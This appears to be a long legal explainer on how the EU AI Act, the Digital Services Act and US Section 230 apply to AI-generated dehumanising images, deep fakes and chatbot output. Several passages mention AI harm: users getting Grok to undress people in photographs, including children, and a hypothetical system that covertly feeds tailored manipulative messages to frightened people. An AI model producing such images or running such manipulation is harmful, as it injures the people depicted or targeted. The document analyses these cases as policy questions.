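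On 30 September 2026 the German cabinet approved a bill that would let courts bar people from elected office if they are sentenced to at least a year in prison for incitement, according to Rath's *Strafrechtsverschärfung* (2026). The ban would be optional and last two to five years, according to Faktenfackel's *NIUS-Kommentar zum Wahlrechtsentzug bei Volksverhetzung*. The German Bar Association raised constitutional objections to an earlier draft in *Regelungsvorhaben RV0022605* (2026), and the AfD questions in its motion whether such a penalty is proportionate. The worry is serious because a government could use a vague speech offence to keep its opponents off the ballot.

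American presidents are better protected than any European lawmaker. In *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave them broad criminal immunity for official acts and suggested that this covers most of their public communications. The immunity hardly matters for the ape clip, since a private citizen could lawfully have posted it. When a user's speech is lawful, the remaining check is usually the platform, which Trump controlled in this case.

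## What does the EU AI Act require of developers and users?

The AI Act's rules on AI-made media, in Article 50, are mostly about whether viewers can find out that AI made it. Developers must mark what their systems generate in a machine-readable form. Deployers must add a visible label if they publish a deep fake, and sometimes if they publish AI-written text. The Act does not forbid portraying a person as vermin. German prosecutors, by contrast, look at what a video expresses and why somebody posted it.

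Article 50 also requires developers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. This rule covers AI-run accounts that argue with humans on social networks. Under the same article, organisations that use AI to read people's emotions or sort them by their biometric features must tell those people they are doing so.

Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the article. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

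### What developers must do

The marking duty in Article 50(2) covers synthetic images, video, audio and text whatever they show, so a cartoon rat needs a mark as much as a lifelike politician does. The Commission lists possible techniques, including metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) and watermarks hidden in the picture itself. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, generally calls for several layers of marking.

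Developers must also make sure people have a tool to read the marks. A journalist who checks a suspicious clip should get a plain-language answer about whether AI generated or altered it. The marks should survive ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, and different companies' systems should work with each other. Developers only have to do what is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

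A mark shows that AI made the content but not who made it. The Commission says developers should not process information about the creator when marking content, for data protection reasons. The mark might still reveal the tool, because a developer may rely on its own detector until common standards exist, and a match would point to that developer's system. This would help in a case like the Obama clip, where nobody has publicly named the AI tool. But Xerias's video dates from October 2025, and developers do not have to add marks to older output.

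Minor corrections such as removing red-eye are exempt from marking, but replacing a face is not, because it changes what the picture means. If someone used an AI tool today to put the Obamas' faces on apes, its developer would have to mark the result. If they generated only the apes and added the faces in ordinary editing software, the developer would have to mark the ape footage, but the mark might not survive the editing.

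Article 50 applies to AI systems released under open-source licences, but it doesn't cover an open-weight model on its own, because a model is not a complete system. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build marking in. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a product, such as an image app, so someone who runs the model itself at home may make pictures with no mark.

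### What deployers must do

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a deep fake. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the developer's hidden mark. The disclosure must reach each viewer by the time they first encounter the content, and a notice in the terms of use is not enough. For a video, this usually means a label at the start, and another later if people are likely to join partway through.

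The rule for text is narrower. It applies to text that AI has written or substantially changed, if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics. The deployer does not have to label the text if someone takes editorial responsibility for it and either a competent person has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. The review must include fact-checking, so correcting the spelling is not enough. A party newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written article that likens migrants to parasites without a label, provided its editor had reviewed it properly. German prosecutors could still charge the people responsible under section 130.

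Deployers outside the EU have the same duties if they foresee that people in the EU will see the content. The Commission considers posting a deep fake on the open internet enough to meet this condition. On paper, these duties reach further than the EU's rules on hate speech, but a European authority would struggle to collect a fine from a campaign consultant in Texas.

### Private users, reposters and platforms

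The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's examples include deep fakes on a family Christmas card and deep fakes that someone makes in a personal capacity and spreads on social media, so reaching the public does not in itself end the exemption.

The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity, or does it as part of a job or freelance work. The owner of an anonymous account like Xerias's would lose it by earning a regular income from the videos. Employees act under their employer's authority, so if a party's staff make a deep fake, the party is the deployer. If the party hires an advertising agency and leaves decisions about AI to it, the agency is the deployer. The guidelines give no example of an unpaid activist who makes deep fakes for a cause. Such a person is not at work, but campaigning is hardly "purely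 personal" either, so the authorities will have to decide whether the exemption applies.

Someone who only reposts a video is not a deployer, because they had no authority over the AI system that made it. Whoever ran Trump's account would therefore not be a deployer if they only shared what others had made. The exemption for personal use does not cover developers, who must mark pictures as AI-generated even when a private user makes them.

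Under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, a service that only hosts or transmits other people's AI content is likewise not a deployer and has no liability for it under the AI Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help users recognise AI content, but any legal duty to do so must come from other laws, chiefly the Digital Services Act. A platform that offers its own image generator, as X's corporate group does with Grok, is also a developer and must mark the output.

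### A fake bribe and a cartoon rat

Suppose a political party wants to damage a rival mayor and asks an AI tool for two videos. One shows a lifelike copy of the mayor taking an envelope of cash from a builder. The other shows a cartoon rat with the mayor's face gnawing through the town's savings.

The Commission breaks the definition of a deep fake into four conditions: the content must (1) closely resemble something that (2) exists or plausibly could exist and (3) is a person, object, place, entity or event, and it must (4) be capable of misleading someone into thinking it is authentic or truthful.

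The bribe video meets all four conditions. It looks like the mayor, such meetings happen, and viewers could believe it. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech. Whether the party meant to deceive anyone doesn't matter. If children or people who know little about AI are likely to see the video, it may be enough that they would be fooled, even if the average viewer would not be.

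The video of a rat with the mayor's face is almost certainly not a deep fake under the Act, because the Commission excludes scenes that defy nature and could not mislead anyone. Its examples of content that is not a deep fake include elephants driving cars, mice arguing about cheese and a cartoon version of a historical picture. The developer must mark the file, but the party does not have to label it, so voters may see no sign that AI was involved.

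The Obama clip probably isn't a deep fake either, because few viewers would mistake an ape with Barack Obama's face for a real creature. It is a slightly harder case, though, because the faces were recognisably the Obamas' and realism makes a clip more likely to count as a deep fake.

Some dehumanising content would need a label. For example, a party that made and published a lifelike video of asylum seekers living in filth and fighting over scraps would have to disclose the use of AI, because the video shows something that could happen. The label would correct the false impression that the scene took place, but the portrayal would be just as contemptuous.

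A lighter rule applies to deep fakes in evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission interprets this exception strictly, so the ordinary rule applies if the audience might be unsure whether a video is satire, or if the video is partly informative. Trump's video of Obama's arrest would be a borderline case. It was obviously fake to many viewers, but others might have taken it as news because it came from a president.

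The table shows how the rules apply to five pieces of content made with a developer's online tool.

| Content | Deep fake? | Must the developer mark it? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike video of the mayor taking a bribe, made and published by a rival party | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same video, made and posted by a private person who earns nothing from it | Yes | Yes | No |
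| Lifelike video of the mayor in an obviously comic scene that mocks the town's budget, made and published by a party | Yes | Yes | Yes, but discreetly |
| Cartoon of the mayor as a rat, made and published by a party | Almost certainly not | Yes | No |
| AI-written article that calls the mayor's voters vermin, reviewed by a responsible editor | No, because the definition excludes text | Yes | No |

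### Deadlines, fines and supervision

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave them the extra time.

Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for businesses, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The maximum for a developer with a turnover of €2 billion is therefore €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000.

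National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of developers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, or whose system is part of a very large platform. Grok on X fits both descriptions. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach without being the target or proving harm. But the only breach of Article 50 that someone could allege over the rat video is a missing mark.

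Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the code of practice. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have formally assessed the code as adequate for this purpose. Regulators will check signatories mainly against the code. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

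### The ban on nudifier tools

The same amendments added to the practices banned under Article 5 of the Act. Since 2 December 2026, the list has included AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records that members approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

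A developer who sells a "nudifier" app, made to undress people in photographs, clearly breaks the ban. The developer of a general image generator can also break it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes to the system, and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this reliably. The regulation suggests training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. The developer does not have to want the images, so this is close to a rule against carelessness. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the maximum under Article 50.

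Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material. Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026), in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'*, describe the ban as covering users who create the images, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who act privately. If a pupil used an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate, prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law.

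Lawmakers could write a similar ban on pictures of people as vermin, but it would be much harder to apply. Software can learn to recognise a naked body, and whether the person consented is a question of fact, but whether a rat in a headscarf is bigotry or satire depends on what the user means by it. Lawmakers also kept caricature out of the nudifier ban, which covers only realistic depictions. The regulation's preamble expressly excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, so a cartoon of a mayor as a naked pig would not be covered. In the preamble, lawmakers justify the ban's limit on free expression partly by its narrow scope.

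### Could the rules on manipulation apply?

Article 5 also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

A rat cartoon would hardly ever meet this standard. It is crude and open about its message, and it leaves viewers as able to decide for themselves as a hostile speech would. Proving that it caused harm would also be as difficult as in a claim for damages. The ban could more plausibly apply to a system that identifies lonely or frightened people and covertly feeds each of them tailored messages until they join attacks on a minority. Even then, the objection would be to the technique, so messages calling the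 minority criminals would be as unlawful as messages calling them rats.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models might go a little further. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025 and separate from the code on marking, lists harmful manipulation as one of the risks to examine. This risk covers strategic attempts to change the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

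A developer following the code might find that its model could run a campaign to turn voters against a minority, and then train it to refuse. This could reduce dehumanising content as a side effect. But the duty concerns what a model makes possible on a large scale, so a developer could meet it and still let a user make one picture of the mayor as a rat. Smaller image generators will usually fall below the threshold, and they may be enough to make such pictures.

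### The case for a transparency rule

Article 50's strengths come from requiring so little judgement. A developer can mark every output automatically without working out whether a picture is hateful, so the duty gives it no reason to refuse lawful requests. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026) stresses that the article requires transparency and is not a restriction. A satirist can still publish the rat without an official having to decide whether it is funny.

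Platforms can also use the marks to find AI content, and researchers such as those at the Wesleyan Media Project could use them to count it more accurately.

The Commission says that labelling content as AI-made does not affect whether it is illegal, so German prosecutors could still charge the activist who posted the mosque video.

The main objection is that the Act was designed for a harm other than dehumanisation. The Commission justifies Article 50 by the risks of deception, fraud, impersonation and manipulation, but someone who recognises the mayor in a picture of a rat has not been deceived. The duty to label therefore weakens as a picture becomes less believable, however degrading it is. Only the developer must act on the rat picture, by marking it, and most voters will never look for the mark. A developer that marks every file can comply fully with Article 50 while letting users make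 as many vermin pictures as they like.

The exemption for private users keeps regulators away from things like family jokes, but it also covers unpaid makers of political deep fakes, who may reach as many people as a political party does. Viewers who get used to labels may start to trust unlabelled content, including deep fakes that private users lawfully post.

Marks can also be lost when content is copied. A user can take a screenshot, which usually discards the metadata, or record the screen, as some of Trump's defenders say happened with the Obama clip. A good watermark might survive this, but the Act requires only what is technically feasible. It also provides no penalty for a platform that strips out the marks when it compresses a video.

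## What does the EU Digital Services Act require of platforms?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers platforms that only host other people's AI videos, while the AI Act does not. The Digital Services Act's rules on illegal content are the same whether a person or a model made the video. They shield a platform from liability for illegal content until the platform learns of it, after which the platform is expected to act. The Act also requires the largest services to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can come from lawful content too.

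| Service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any hosting service, from web hosts to social networks | Accept reports of illegal content and decide on them, give users reasons for removals, alert the authorities to suspected threats to life |
| Online platforms, except those of small companies | Also handle complaints about these decisions and take part in out-of-court disputes |
| Very large platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Also assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for yearly audits, publish an archive of advertisements and give researchers data |

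The Act applies to any company that offers such services in the EU, wherever it is based. The service must have a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users there. Being accessible from Europe is not enough. Truth Social may therefore fall outside the Act. X, where the ape clip first appeared, is one of the very large platforms.

### The hosting exemption

Article 6 protects a service from liability for content that it stores at a user's request. The service keeps this protection if it does not know that the content is illegal, or if it quickly removes or blocks the content once it knows. In claims for damages, it also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A platform whose staff had read news reports about a video calling for members of a minority to be murdered would struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody had formally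 reported the video.

Article 8 bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post. Platforms may still look for illegal content voluntarily, and under Article 7 they don't lose their exemption from liability just for doing so in good faith.

If a platform loses the exemption, a claimant or prosecutor must still show that it broke another law, because Article 6 is only a defence. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, for instance, requires intent, so a prosecutor would need evidence that someone at the company knew about the video and at least accepted that it was hateful.

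### What happens after a report

Article 16 requires every hosting service to let anyone report content they consider illegal. The person reporting should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact web address, provide their name and email address, and confirm they are acting in good faith. The service must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and tell the person the result.

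A report gives a platform knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent service could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A video that tells viewers to kill members of a named religion would meet this test. A cartoon that might be satire would often fail it, so a platform could leave the cartoon up and keep its exemption from liability.

A report also gives the platform knowledge of only the specific item reported. If an activist generates 200 versions of a video with different rats, a report about one doesn't clearly oblige the platform to look for the other 199.

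Critics of such systems worry about over-blocking, in which companies remove lawful content to avoid liability for unlawful content. A platform loses little by deleting one satirical video but risks its exemption from liability by keeping an illegal one. The Act tries to counter this by giving the uploader a right to reasons and, on all but the smallest platforms, at least six months to complain. Staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. The uploader can then go to a certified dispute body for free or a nominal fee, but the body's decision does not bind the platform.

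People whose reports a platform rejects have the same rights to complain. They may need those rights more, since platforms removed almost none of the posts reported in the Indian study of anti-Muslim AI images.

### A video that is illegal in one member state

Suppose an activist uses an AI tool to make a video of rats carrying rainbow flags through a town hall, captions it "Time for pest control" and posts it on X during a local election campaign. In Germany this may well be incitement, because a court can treat gay people as a "section of the population". The video would be lawful in a neighbouring member state that punishes only what the EU's Framework Decision requires, because the decision's list of protected groups does not mention sexual orientation.

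The Digital Services Act does not define hate speech. It treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law, or the law of any member state that is compatible with EU law. A German user can therefore report the video under section 130, and if it is clear enough that the video is illegal, X must act or lose the exemption. X could block the video for users in Germany, or remove it everywhere for breaking its own rules.

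A German court could also order X to remove the video. Article 9 limits an order's territorial scope to what is strictly necessary, which would normally mean Germany, so people in other countries would still be able to see it.

A user in the neighbouring state can also report it, and X must answer because anyone who considers content illegal can use the reporting system. But X has no legal duty to remove it there. If the caption instead told followers to burn down a particular gay bar that night, X would also have to inform the authorities promptly.

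### Russmedia and personal data

In December 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, limited the hosting exemption in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). The case began in 2018, when an unidentified person posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on a Romanian online marketplace owned by Russmedia, using her photographs and telephone number without her consent. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court ruled for Russmedia because it was only a host.

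The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It reasoned that the public could see the advertisement only because of the marketplace. Before publishing, the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has their explicit consent. Otherwise it must refuse the advertisement, unless another GDPR exception applies. It must also try to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. The hosting exemption does not release it from these duties.

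The facts of the Russmedia case predate the Digital Services Act, and the judgment concerned an older directive with similar rules. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, treats the ruling as also applying to the Act's liability exemption, and expects it to affect social networks that have enough control over the personal data in their users' posts. Mondaq's *CJEU Russmedia platforms responsible for personal data in advertisements* adds that victims of deepfakes may sometimes be able to hold the platform itself liable.

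Other lawyers are more cautious. VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025) says it is a misunderstanding to think the judgment ends the exemption, and an analysis on LexBlog warns against overstating the judgment's value as a precedent. The case was about advertisements, which a marketplace can check before publication far more easily than X can check every post. Applying the duty to a whole social network would come close to the general monitoring that Article 8 rules out, and over-blocking would be hard to avoid.

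Even a broad reading would help only some targets of dehumanising content. A video of a swarm of rats with rainbow flags identifies nobody, so it contains no personal data. If one rat had the face of a gay councillor, the video would contain personal data, and arguably sensitive data about sexual orientation. The councillor might then have a claim against X that gay residents in general would not have. But X could argue that satire or political debate justified the video, or that the councillor had already made the information public.

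### Systemic risks and lawful content

The second layer of the Act can apply to the video even if it is lawful. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess their systemic risks at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, including human dignity and non-discrimination. They also include gender-based violence and harm to civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors and mental well-being. Platforms must examine how their recommendations, moderation and advertising affect these risks, and whether people use fake accounts to manipulate the service.

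Article 35 requires very large platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks they find. A single video with a few hundred views would hardly be a systemic risk, but hundreds of AI-made versions could be if X's algorithm pushed them into voters' feeds just before an election. X could stop its algorithm from promoting them, or act against accounts that post them in bulk. The Act does not require X to delete lawful videos, and X must consider how its measures affect free expression.

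One possible measure is to label AI-made content prominently, but the Digital Services Act describes this content much as the AI Act defines a deep fake. X might therefore have to label a lifelike video of a mayor taking a bribe, but this provision would not cover the rats.

The Commission has started to use this layer against the design of platforms. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* objects to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations, a charge that does not depend on any single video being illegal. On 3 December 2026 the Commission also preliminarily found Meta in breach over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta had not sufficiently assessed tactics such as AI-made impersonations of public figures, and that its assessment of this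 risk had remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. Neither finding is final, and the Meta case concerns deception rather than dehumanisation.

"Negative effects on civic discourse" is vague, so a government could press a platform to treat insults from the government's opponents as a systemic risk. The platform chooses its own measures, which reduces this danger but also lets an unwilling company do very little. Articles 34 and 35 give the councillor no right to have a particular lawful video removed.

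### The investigation of Grok on X

The systemic-risk duties can also cover an AI tool that a platform builds into its service. X has built Grok into its service since 2024, letting users generate text and images and get background information on posts, according to the Commission statement published by IT-Online. Article 34 covers a platform's "related systems" as well as the service itself, and requires a risk assessment before the platform introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on its risks.

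In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says it will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment before launching them. At the same time, the Commission extended an investigation from December 2023 to cover the risks of X's recommender systems, including the switch to one based on Grok (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*).

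The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. She concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product. She worries that these self-assessments will achieve little if companies can choose which of their services to cover.

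Anyone can check the reports for the omission, but in early December 2026, more than ten months after opening its investigation, the Commission had still not decided whether the omission broke the law. The investigation could end with a finding of breach and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or with commitments from X that the Commission accepts. X's later restrictions on Grok's image editing do not show whether X assessed the risks before launch. While the investigation is open, national regulators cannot pursue the same suspected breaches.

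The investigation concerns sexual images, so it will not settle whether X must stop Grok from drawing minorities as rats. But if the Commission decides that X's assessment must include Grok, the same reasoning would apply to risks to dignity and elections. Vergnolle points out that child sexual abuse material is the most clearly illegal type of content. If the Commission cannot enforce the Act against it, she doubts that it will be able to do so against more contested material.

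It is also unclear whether the hosting exemption covers Grok's pictures. Article 6 shields X from liability only for information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. If a user generates a picture and posts it, X can argue that the user provided it. That argument is weaker if Grok's own account posts the picture in reply to a request, because the user supplied only the words.

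### Chatbots and standalone image generators

ChatGPT is the first chatbot the Commission has designated under the Act, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified it as a very large online search engine, and its additional duties begin in January 2027. The Commission has not designated Grok separately but is investigating it as part of X.

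To count as a search engine under the Act, a service must in principle cover the whole web. ChatGPT's search function does this and has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. But many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unsettled whether the Act's duties cover those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging service. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a system related to the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess the chat function's risks too. The same case could be made for ChatGPT's image generator.

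A standalone image generator is harder to classify. It isn't a search engine, because it does not search websites. It also differs from an online platform, which stores content that users supply and spreads it to the public at their request. The generator makes new content and returns it to one person, who may then post it elsewhere. The company might count as a hosting service for the pictures it keeps in users' accounts, but the reporting system that hosting services must provide achieves little if nobody else can see those pictures.

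The generator would look more like a platform if its app had a public gallery where users shared their pictures. But it would not count as one if the gallery were only a minor, purely ancillary feature that users could not use separately. It would have no systemic-risk duties unless it had 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Two people could therefore make the same picture of rats with different legal consequences for the companies behind their tools. If one used Grok inside X, the Act's risk duties would arguably cover both making and spreading the picture, but if the other used a separate app and posted the result on X, the duties would cover only the spreading. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the Commission's position that large AI models can fall under the Act if a company integrates them into a designated service.

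### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had breached the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three reasons: X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, its advertising archive was unreliable and not transparent enough, and it had not given researchers proper access to public data. The Commission did not fine X for anything that users had posted.

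X's breaches over advertisements and data still matter for dehumanising content. Researchers need the data to count AI-made videos on X and see how far they spread, and X's advertisement archive should show who paid to promote an advertisement. The obstacles researchers faced had undermined studies of several systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

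In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these two problems. X promised an advertising archive with better search functions, faster responses and more information about each advertisement, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X*. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan, and The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that an outside auditor will check the results. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission said it would monitor X closely.

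X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in the case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A senior department official, Brett Shumate, accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". His objection applies to the Act's basic design as well as the fine, because the Act covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it in court.

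## Does Section 230 protect companies that offer AI tools?

Section 230 gives American platforms a stronger defence than the EU's hosting exemption, because a platform can keep it even after learning that a post is unlawful. It is much less clear whether the law protects a company whose own model generated the text or image. Congress passed it in 1996 for services that carry other people's words, and an AI tool also generates new material.

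Section 230 rarely matters for dehumanising content in the United States, because the First Amendment already protects most of it, such as a cartoon of a mayor as a rat. Repealing Section 230 would not give the Obamas a claim over the ape clip. But some degrading posts also make a false statement of fact, such as the claim that Michelle Obama is a man. The target of such a post may have a case, and Section 230 could then determine whether the developer can be held liable or only the user.

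### What the statute covers

Section 230 bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Social networks, websites and online AI tools count as interactive computer services because they give many people access to a server. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

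Congress passed Section 230 in response to court decisions that could make a service liable for the offensive posts it missed if it had removed others, so the safest course was to remove nothing. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) recounts this history and lists the exceptions. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or certain sex-trafficking cases. Under the intellectual property exception, Kenny Loggins could still have sued a platform over his song in the fighter-jet video.

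The words "or user" in Section 230 protect people who repost other people's content. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), Ilena Rosenthal had posted someone else's article, which accused a doctor of stalking, to two internet newsgroups. The California Supreme Court held that the law protected her even though she had chosen to post it. The court added that a person who takes an active part in creating a defamatory post could still be liable.

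Whoever ran Trump's account would have a Section 230 defence for the ape clip if they only reposted it, but Xerias would not, because Xerias made it. An editor who joined the ape frames to the election video would have a defence for each clip, but perhaps not for any new message the combination conveyed.

### Testing four AI outputs

Courts decide whether a company helped to create content by asking whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for housing. The site made users answer questions on subjects such as their sex and sexual orientation, and housing groups said this broke discrimination law.

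Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* that the site lost its protection for the answers because it had required them. It kept its protection for an open "Additional Comments" box, where users could write whatever they liked, because the box was a "neutral tool" that did not push anyone towards discrimination.

Suppose a campaign worker uses an AI tool to attack a mayor who has never taken a bribe or committed any other crime. The worker publishes the output, and the mayor sues the tool's developer for defamation.

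| What the worker asks for | What the tool produces | Does Section 230 protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A leaflet that includes a rumour the worker has pasted in | The rumour, word for word | Very probably |
| A summary of news stories about the mayor | A paragraph saying that police charged the mayor, when the stories say they charged the mayor's driver | Doubtful |
| A lifelike picture, described in detail, of the mayor taking cash from a builder | That picture | Unsettled |
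| A cartoon of the mayor as a rat in the town hall | The cartoon, plus a newspaper headline that calls the mayor a convicted thief | Probably not |

The leaflet is the easiest case because the worker supplied the false statement and the tool only repeated it. Quotations from websites are similar, and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) an appeals court protected Google over the short extracts it shows beside search results. But an accurate quotation can still mislead. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with the part of a medical page headed "Do Not Do This". They think a court might refuse protection there because the system's selection of text caused the danger.

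In the news summary example, no journalist wrote that police had charged the mayor. The developer can point out that the summary drew on other people's articles, but the error appeared only when the model combined them. Two rulings outside generative AI support the mayor's position. Villanueva cites a case in which a federal appeals court refused to apply Section 230 where a company's own processing of public records had allegedly introduced the mistakes. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that another court treated the data company LiveRamp as a content provider of the dossiers it compiled about people.

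The detailed prompt is a harder case. The worker invented the bribe, so the developer can argue that the defamatory idea came entirely from the user and that the tool would have drawn a harmless scene just as readily. The mayor can reply that few people would believe an anonymous written rumour, but the model supplied the realism that makes the picture look like evidence. The statute covers anyone responsible "in part" for creating content, so the worker and the developer could both be content providers.

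In the last case the worker asked only for a rat and didn't mention theft. The developer would have to argue that the headline came from its training data, which other people wrote. If the tool had added flies and sewage instead, the picture would be more degrading, but those details assert no fact, so the mayor would have no defamation claim and the developer wouldn't need Section 230.

### The dispute over generative AI

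Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley think basic language models will often fall outside Section 230 because they compose new text. They place AI systems on a spectrum between a search engine, which retrieves what others have written, and a creative engine, which writes new text. A system has a better chance of protection if it stays closer to quotation.

Henderson and colleagues also point out that a developer might weaken its legal defence by taking more care over safety training. If it hires people to write example answers and trains the system on them, the output looks more like the developer's own speech. If it relies on ratings from ordinary users, it has a better claim to protection, but those users can manipulate the system.

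Where a model runs may also matter. A company that hosts another developer's model is probably protected as a host, though the developer may not be. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer may not be using an "interactive computer service", although Henderson and colleagues note that small design changes, such as letting the model check the time online, could bring the setup within the definition.

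Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, say they never meant it to shield companies from the consequences of products they create. *The Debate Over Liability for AI-Generated Content* (Rheins, 2023) quotes them and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that Section 230 was not an adequate framework for generative AI. Judges need not follow what legislators say decades after passing a law, but Wyden and Cox's statements make it harder to argue that the law was meant to protect AI.

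Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. He said that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", and suggested that Section 230 does not protect such content because it goes beyond selecting or analysing what others wrote. Opponents of Section 230 protection for AI often cite the remark, but it carries little legal weight. Gorsuch offered it as an assumption while asking about YouTube's recommendations, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

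Supporters of extending Section 230 to AI tools argue that a tool does nothing until a user writes a prompt, and that it builds its answers from material other people wrote. Jess Miers made this case on Techdirt in 2023, arguing for broad protection of output that derives from other people's content. The law firm Crowell & Moring draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court compared Twitter's recommendation algorithm to passive infrastructure. That comparison is of limited help because *Taamneh* was about aiding terrorism rather than Section 230, and Twitter's algorithm passed on posts that users had already written.

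There is also a practical case for protection. Rheins notes that large companies can afford lawsuits over their models' output but start-ups may not be able to, so liability could leave the market to the companies that already dominate it. Liability could also lead to over-blocking, since an AI tool that refused to make any picture of a real politician would block satire as well as the forged bribe.

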